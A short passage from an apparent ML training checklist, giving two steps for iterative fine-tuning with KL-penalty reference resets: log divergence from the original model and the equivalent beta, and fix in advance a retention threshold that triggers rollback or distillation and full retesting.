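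6. After every reset, log KL from the original as well as from the new reference, and record the equivalent single-round beta. A run on its fifth round at 0.3 should carry the label 0.06.
7. Decide in advance which retention result would stop the run. If a value has weakened past that point, return to an earlier checkpoint or distil from the snapshot, then repeat the full set of tests against the original.
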